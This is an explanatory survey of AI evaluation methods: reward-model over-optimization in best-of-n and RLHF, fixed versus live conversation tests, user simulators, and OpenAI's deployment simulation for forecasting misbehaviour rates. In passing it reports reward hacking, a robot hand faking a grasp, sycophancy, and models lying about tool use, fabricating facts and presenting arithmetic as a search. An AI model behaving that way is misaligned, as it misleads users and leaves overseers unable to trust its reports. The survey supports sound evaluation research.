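A developer then uses the reward model to change the responses. Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods favor good responses, but they also favor responses that the reward model overrates.

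Suppose 99% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% cite invented sources. Their true quality is 0, but the reward model scores them all 2. It misranks a random pair of answers only when exactly one of them cites invented sources, so its accuracy is about 98%.

The chance that none of the n answers has invented sources is 0.99ⁿ. The best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the expected true quality of the selected answer is 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

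| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of selecting invented sources | Average true quality | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.92 |

Quality peaks at n = 9 or 10 and then collapses, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model's measured accuracy stays at 98% throughout because it comes from unselected answers. The log still contains evidence of the problem, since the reward model would get about 20 of 1,000 held-out pairs wrong, and all of them would involve invented sources. A tester could notice this pattern by reading the errors, but not just by counting them.

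### How much optimization a reward model can take

This rise and fall is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

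They measured how far each policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

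The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but the group found no simple rule for the effect of adding comparisons.

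Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve, and prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more benefit unless the developer collects more data. Data also brings sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises √log M by only 41%.

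The group tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model and selected among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish quickly but gives little reason to prefer √log M to log M. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

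### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. This is strong evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness when selection is mild. In the example above, choosing among 16 answers still gives an average quality of 0.80, so a test with only 16 responses would not show the later collapse.

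Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. The group used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weak policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, at around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had been built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

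*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, found weaker agreement even for best-of-n. Its rankings of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and the two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so even the 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

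The two uses differ partly because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the updates are small, even if the responses are ranked perfectly. Multiplying every score by a constant won't fix this if the reward model's scores vary widely across responses the policy almost never gives.

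*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread by the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. It also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n but can make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow.

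The experiment trained reward models on different mixtures of an existing preference log and new response pairs generated by the policy. It also included a perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores, made by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing log's responses |
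|---|---|---|---|
| All new pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half new pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No new pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, bunched scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate reward model had improved the policy much less than the less accurate ones. Across six reward models, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing log's responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of a model built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy still matters over longer training, because policies trained with inaccurate reward models stop improving sooner and may get worse. In a separate test with public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy being trained.

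*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that the effect of a mistake also depends on the policy. A policy-gradient update weights each response by its current probability, so overrating a response the policy almost never gives has little effect at first. This guarantee weakens quickly with longer training, and it doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, where a rare response has 256 chances to appear if n is 256.

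Some reward errors even help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, accurate rewards can draw the policy to the mediocre answer and keep it there for a long time. Underrating the mediocre answer avoids this, although an accuracy test would count it as an error. Shang and colleagues proved these results for simplified policies with a single prompt. They also devised accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted them poorly.

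In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a reward model's accuracy did not predict whether training with it would succeed. They compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between responses. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers then used each model to train the same smaller policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

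The explanations suggest why. A reward model may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but for its bullet points rather than its sympathy. A policy trained on those judgments can earn reward by adding bullet points. RRM-32B's explanations missed the real reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, which counts a judgment as correct only if the choice and the explanation are both right. Across their reward models, this score correlated with the trained policies' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But the low figures for accuracy depend heavily on one model, RRM-32B, for which accuracy was a very poor guide. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92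 for fidelity, so accuracy was a fair guide. The fidelity score also relies on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them.

### How much does fresh preference data help?

Despite these problems, preference data is reusable and cheaper than live trials, as other logs are. It also records human judgments of qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity. When a policy's responses start to differ from the logged ones, the developer can collect comparisons of the new responses.

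*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline from online RLHF. In offline RLHF, the original policy writes all the responses that people compare, so the fitted reward model doesn't influence the data. In online RLHF, the policy trained on earlier feedback writes the next responses.

Fresh comparisons are useful because optimization makes the answers that the reward model overrates more common. In the earlier example, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs from the original policy contrast an ordinary answer with one that has invented sources. If the developer instead takes pairs from the answers selected by best-of-64, about 500 of 1,000 show this contrast, and a reward model retrained on them should soon stop overrating invented sources.

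Gao and colleagues predicted that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k equal stages and training a new reward model for each would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one stage to four would add 1.39βd, and going from four to 16 would add the same amount again. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that the distances covered in the stages sum to d.

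*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the original model got negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive scores at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained.

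Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. Training it on only the newest comparisons kept the amount constant and still clearly beat the first round, so newer comparisons helped even without more of them. When Wolf and colleagues continued training an over-optimized policy instead of restarting, better reward models often couldn't fix it.

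The largest reported gain is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Its best method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selects the pair whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome according to 100 variants of the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

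Freshness accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, since the method also chooses more informative pairs. Updating the policy online without choosing pairs this way did much better than offline training but not as well as the full method, and so did collecting new responses every 25,600 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the preferences and judged the final policies, so the saving could differ with real people.

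Constant refreshing takes a lot of work because someone has to judge new responses throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that requires less judging, in which the developer generates one batch of pairs from the current policy before training and mixes it with older data. The experiment by Razin and colleagues supports mixing new and old pairs. Making half the pairs new brought most of the improvement in accuracy on the policy's own responses, while accuracy on the existing log's responses barely fell.

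Fresh data still covers only what the current policy produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also points out. If the policy never gives an excellent answer, no one can prefer it. Refreshing the data also doesn't correct people's mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Experiments in which a gold model defines the right answer can't measure this problem.

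Refreshing also leaves each comparison as short as before. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and actions with delayed consequences to future work. They suggest training a second model to predict future rewards, which would require data on how conversations continue.

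## Do fixed conversations predict how a model handles live ones?

Tests on fixed conversations can give about the same average pass rate as live ones and still be wrong about many individual cases. A model's answer in the last turn depends partly on the assistant's earlier turns, which in a fixed conversation may have come from a different model. Live tests avoid this problem, but most use simulated users, who behave differently from people.

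### Four tests of the same conversation

Suppose a bakery owner with two part-time employees and about $8,000 a month in revenue asks an assistant about a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several turns the owner adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. A good answer points out that the bakery can't do all this. A tester can present the case in four ways:

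| Test | User's messages | Assistant's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single complete prompt | All the facts and the final request at once | None |
| Prefix replay | Fixed | Fixed, and often written by another model |
| Replayed user | Fixed | Written by the model under test |
| Reactive user | Depend on the model's replies | Written by the model under test |

When the user's turns are replayed, the conversation can stop making sense. For example, if the model advises against catering, the recorded owner may carry on as if the model had agreed.

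*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 490 cases, including the bakery, in which a simulated user reacts to the assistant's replies. After each reply, a language model identifies what the assistant did, fixed rules choose the user's next move (such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact), and a language model puts that move into words. Another model extracts evidence from the assistant's final answer, and fixed rules decide whether the answer passes. Nine recent models passed between 43% and 60% of the cases.

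The group also took cases that a model consistently failed or consistently passed with the reactive user and, for each one, put all the user's facts and the final request into a single prompt.

| What the case tests | Average pass rate with a reactive user | Failures that became passes in a single prompt | Passes that remained passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of changing constraints | 92% | 81% | 91% |
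| Combining constraints from different turns | 57% | 78% | 92% |
| Putting a hard rule above a preference | 57% | 55% | 73% |
| Noticing that a request has outgrown the user's means | 25% | 34% | 55% |
| Going back to an unresolved decision | 25% | 2% | 14% |

The first column of percentages covers the nine models. The other two columns cover four models on an earlier version of the cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the first.

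Half of the 320 failures became passes with the single prompt. In those cases the model could handle the problem, but something about the conversation led it to a bad answer. In the last row, however, only 3 of 22 passes remained passes, so the single prompt isn't simply an easier test. One passing model had stopped a user from pitching to clients by referring to problems it had raised earlier. A model given a single prompt has no chance to raise those problems first.

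A single prompt can also leave out information that the model would have asked for. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles in *Interactive Benchmarks*, each a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. All six scored 0% from the story alone. With up to 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer, they scored from 4.3% to 30.4%, so only the interactive test revealed differences between them.

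### Why averages can agree when verdicts don't

Chen and colleagues compared the other three tests on the same 200 cases. Models passed 32.5% with prefix replay, 35.0% with a replayed user and 36.5% with a reactive user. The largest gap between these three is eight cases, which could easily be due to chance. Models passed 43.5% when fixed templates revealed the facts, probably because the templates were worded more plainly than the simulated user's messages.

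The group then looked at cases where one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the reactive user. They gave one model either the user messages or the whole history from the other's conversation, and checked whether its verdict changed to match the other's.

| Change in verdict | Other model's user messages | Other model's whole history |
|---|---|---|
| From fail to pass | 45.8% | 62.5% |
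| From pass to fail | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Any change when a model reused its own conversation | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The user's messages had a large effect even without the other model's replies. A reactive user responds to what the assistant said, so the messages reflect the original conversation. For example, an owner whose assistant questioned the catering plan may go on to talk about staffing, which gives a hint to the next model that receives those messages.

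A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose models A and B each take the same 100 cases. Both pass 20, both fail 40, A alone passes 20 and B alone passes 20, so each scores 40%. Now suppose that giving A the histories from B's conversations reverses A's verdict on 10 of the cases only A passed and 10 of the cases only B passed. A still scores 40%, although 20 of its verdicts have changed.

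Testing two models on histories from only one of them can understate the better model's lead. Suppose that when each model uses its own histories, both pass 20 of 100 cases, A alone passes 30 and B alone passes 10, for scores of 50% and 30%. If the tester uses A's histories for both models, B gains 15 passes and loses 5, which raises its score to 40% and cuts A's lead from 20 points to 10. Using B's histories for both would also halve the lead, by lowering A's score to 40%.

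The size of the effect is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 cases in each direction, which would give each percentage a margin of error of about 14 points. The control shows that a model reusing its own conversation nearly always gets the same verdict, but not how often a fresh conversation between the same model and the same simulated user would end differently. Some of the changes in verdict may therefore come from having any new history, rather than another model's. Either way, one fixed history is weak evidence about how a model would handle that case live.

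The reactive user is also a model, so its quality matters. Chen and colleagues checked 40 of its conversations by hand and found that 35 presented the intended problem faithfully. A language model that received the whole scenario and chose what to reveal presented the problem faithfully in only 3 of 40. Replacing the language model behind the reactive user changed pass rates by at most four points. The cases are deliberately difficult, so the pass rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

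An average may be enough for some purposes, such as forecasting how often a new model will misbehave across many recorded conversations. But a developer who wants to know why a model failed, or which of two similar models to release, needs reliable judgments on individual cases.

### Real people

The gap between a single prompt and a live conversation can be much larger when the user is a person. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a medical scenario, then had to identify a condition that might explain it and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would.

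| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, but people had to describe the right symptoms and then recognize the right suggestion among several. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The participants acted out scenarios, and all three models are now old, so the numbers may not hold for real patients using current models.

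In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer change or return an order, with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%.

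These averages are close, but the results agreed much less at individual levels of difficulty. Tasks that always failed with the simulated customer succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39.0% of the time with people. Across all six levels, the average difference was 15.1 points. Part of this difference comes from how the group chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks would have done better in a second simulated test too.

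The agent also completed fewer tasks for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Its results differed from the simulated results by an average of 20.3 points for the first group and 11.7 for the second. Testing only with simulated customers would not have revealed either gap.

The choice of simulator affects the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake the resulting difference in scores for an improvement in the agent.

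*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than people did, gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more generously.

### Recorded and live websites

Recorded tests of agents that use websites have a similar problem, because they contain only the pages that somebody saved. Mind2Web, a widely used benchmark from 2023, uses saved pages, so an agent can't explore beyond the path the human annotator took. In *An Illusion of Progress* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference path. They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results.

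The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of these tasks, although developers had reported success rates of around 90% for recent agents on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live sites, so this gap doesn't show how recorded tests compare with live ones. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample, compared with 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also agreed poorly with human judgments. A live test can therefore be as misleading as a recorded one if its tasks are too easy or its scoring is unreliable.

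Live sites also make it harder to compare results over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran other agents on Online-Mind2Web, and the best reached 42.3%, compared with Operator's 61%. The sites may have changed between the two tests, so these figures don't show which agent is better.

### When a simulator knows how the conversation ends

Developers often train simulated users on logs of real conversations. To be able to request a particular kind of user, they have a model read each complete conversation and label it, for example as "easily frustrated" or "made a purchase". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages given that label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this introduces a look-ahead bias, because the label depends on what the original agent did later in the conversation.

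Their example is a shop with two products. Customers buy product 1 in 80% of the cases where the agent recommends it, and product 0 in 20%. The agent in the logs recommended each product half the time, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A developer trains a simulator on these logs and, before each simulated conversation, draws the label "purchase" or "no purchase" in the same proportions as in the logs. Half the simulated customers therefore buy regardless of what the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends product 1 has a true success rate of 80%, but it scores 50% in the simulator, the same as the old agent.

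The same thing happens with moods. If customers in the logs got angry because the old agent was unhelpful, a simulator given the label "frustrated" will produce angry customers for even a helpful agent.

Longer conversations make this worse. In principle, a tester could correct for the wrong labels by weighting each simulated conversation, but the weights multiply from turn to turn, as they do in importance weighting. If the weight at each turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of their product after T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. The problem remains even if the simulator writes perfectly natural messages.

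Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies:

1. Use only labels that describe the user before the conversation starts, such as their goal or how patient they are.
2. Have the simulator update the user's state at every turn, using only what has happened so far.
3. Train the simulator with information about the agent it will face, so that it can take the agent's behavior into account.

The first two can be combined. A tester might specify a user who starts in a good mood but has little patience, and let whether the user gets angry depend on the agent's replies. This gives the tester less control, since a good agent may never anger the user, even when the tester wanted to study an angry customer. In experiments on two sets of conversations, the remedies removed the look-ahead bias and kept the natural variety of users' behavior.

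### Does a simulated user react to a different agent?

A simulator can copy its training conversations closely and still respond badly to a new agent. To test for this, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog et al., 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant misread keywords, went off on tangents and searched with incomplete product information. People reported more than twice as much frustration with it (0.16 against 0.06).

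The group then built simulators from conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. One simulator looked up similar human conversations as examples, and another was a model fine-tuned on the human data. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A simulator with only written instructions adapted less realistically.

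None of the simulated shoppers passed for human. A trained classifier told real and simulated conversations apart with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that looked only at words and word pairs reached 92%. This is a smaller concern than how simulated frustration was measured, because a simulated shopper can use unusual words and still react sensibly to bad advice. The frustration measurements came from a language model whose ratings barely correlated with what the real shoppers reported (0.168), although human observers did no better (0.12).

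Kim, Wu and Kim (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026) ran a similar test with programmers. From each of 89 recorded sessions with a coding agent, they extracted what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what had prompted each request. For example, if the user had complained that the recorded agent committed too early, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent does the same. They then replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other to avoid them.

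The score for each replay was the share of goals met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send. With the new simulator, the careful agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is not significantly better than chance. One of these three worked from a script of the user's recorded messages. Its replies were nearly as close to the real user's as the new simulator's were (51.3 against 53.2 out of 100), but in 96% of replays it let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had stepped in. Close agreement with the recording is therefore weak evidence of how a simulator will treat a different agent.

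The careful agent's win rate with the real programmers is unknown and might be well above 66%. The simulator is also limited to requests the user made in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have prompted others. Sixteen programmers read replays of their own sessions and judged that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

Checks on simulators can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as quitting early, approving broken work or favoring one agent. They then applied four published sets of quality measures. No set caught more than six of the faults, and none caught the favoritism, which directly distorts a comparison between agents. Some measures gave higher scores to simulators that approved broken work. The group's own measures caught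 all ten faults, but the group had also designed the faults.

### Do simulated results carry over to customers?

The most direct comparison with a deployed system comes from the Brazilian bank Nubank. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of an agent that had handled customers' questions about card deliveries. For each version, they scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones on the same five kinds of failure. The simulated and real scores correlated at r = 0.74.

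With only four versions, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. A random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model, ranked the best version last, so a developer can't assume that every simulated customer will give a reliable ranking.

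The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. About 15% used at least 200 words in a conversation, compared with 0.1% of real customers. The worst version's failure rate was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production, so the simulator was more useful for comparing versions than for predicting how often they would fail.

Nubank then used simulation to choose changes and tested two of them on customers. It first replaced the card delivery agent with one that handled a wider range of tasks. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, rose by 36.7 points. Later, the bank tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and selected one based on Qwen3.5. In simulation,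 this model was better than the existing one at completing conversations but much worse at retrieving information, so the developers revised its prompt before the live test. The share of customers who finished without a person rose by another 8.8 points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

These gains are real, and simulation let the bank try many more ideas than it could have tested on customers. But they are weaker evidence that the simulator predicts live results. The first live test compared two agents with different tasks. The bank also reported live results only for candidates that did well enough in simulation, so we can't tell how many good candidates the simulator rejected. Two of the study's authors also work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

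## Can replayed user conversations forecast a new model's misbehaviour?

A developer with a large store of real conversations can test a new model on what people asked, without simulating the users. OpenAI does this before releases to estimate how often a model will lie about its work, produce banned content or misbehave in other ways. Half of its published forecasts for ChatGPT were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate measured after release. But in its one blind test, the method did no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

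### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It starts with an older model in public use and a candidate to replace it:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
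2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Grade all the new replies with fixed instructions. The share that shows a given behavior is the forecast for that behavior, and the developer freezes it.
5. After release, grade the candidate's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

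In a replayed conversation, everything up to the user's last message is fixed, including the older model's replies. The new model generates only the final reply and the reasoning and tool calls behind it, and no user responds. This is prefix replay on a random sample of conversations, so the average result can estimate how often the new model would misbehave in real use. Failure rates on prompts that a developer picked for their difficulty can't directly estimate that rate.

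Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. The forecast therefore predicts this grader's results. If the grader misses some kind of lie, both figures will omit it, and the omission won't count as a forecast error.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviors, 11 of them kinds of harmful content and the rest mostly forms of dishonesty. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were blind, because the team froze them before looking at the results, but it waited until after the release to do so in order to include improvements to the method.

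OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 cases over the three model changes. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

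The search for new misbehavior would also have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents the step as a search. It was the only new kind of misbehavior the team knew of in this period, and it was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence about whether the search would find a rarer kind.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5. A simpler forecast, that each behavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model, proved hard to beat. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

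| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the first three rows more accurately than the assumption of no change did, but the last three less accurately. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

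Over all 20 behaviors, the simulation was closer for 11, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. If the real rate is q and the forecast is p, the forecast loses about

q ln(q/p) − q + p

compared with a perfect one. Doubling both rates doubles the loss, so missing a common behavior by a given factor costs more than missing a rare one. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly canceled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The test of whether the simulation beat the no-change forecast gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support at all.

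An earlier version of this analysis favored the simulation because it listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team corrected this mistake and another that had made the difficult prompts look worse. After the second correction, the simulation still gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team no longer counts this as a confirmed prediction because it made that correction after seeing the results.

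The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this split to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much.

### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because the older model's conversations differ from those the new model will have. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on conversations it had itself begun. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

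forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / C).

A is GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, B is its rate when it continues its own, and C is its real rate. A/B measures the effect of using the older conversations, including any change in what users ask. B/C measures the effect of the test environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same for both. The two errors can partly cancel.

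With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, flaws in the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated replies differently from the system that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a replay in which the browser works differently could suppress behaviour that involves it, such as calculator hacking. Using older conversations may have mattered less because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, were released only months apart, and have users who ask for much the same things.

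A fault in the environment does less damage to forecasts of whether a rate will rise or fall, because these compare two models in the same environment. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulated direction was right even though both simulated figures were too low.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes forecasts made before release by replaying user conversations. One forecast was that about 0.056% of replies would contain harassment. The report calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases, because the rates measured in GPT-5.4's replayed conversations still differed from those in real use.

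Using more recent conversations might reduce the other error. The typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, to read files, run programs or change a database. A replay can't safely repeat these calls on live systems, since an untested model might leak data or delete something. The systems have also changed since the original task.

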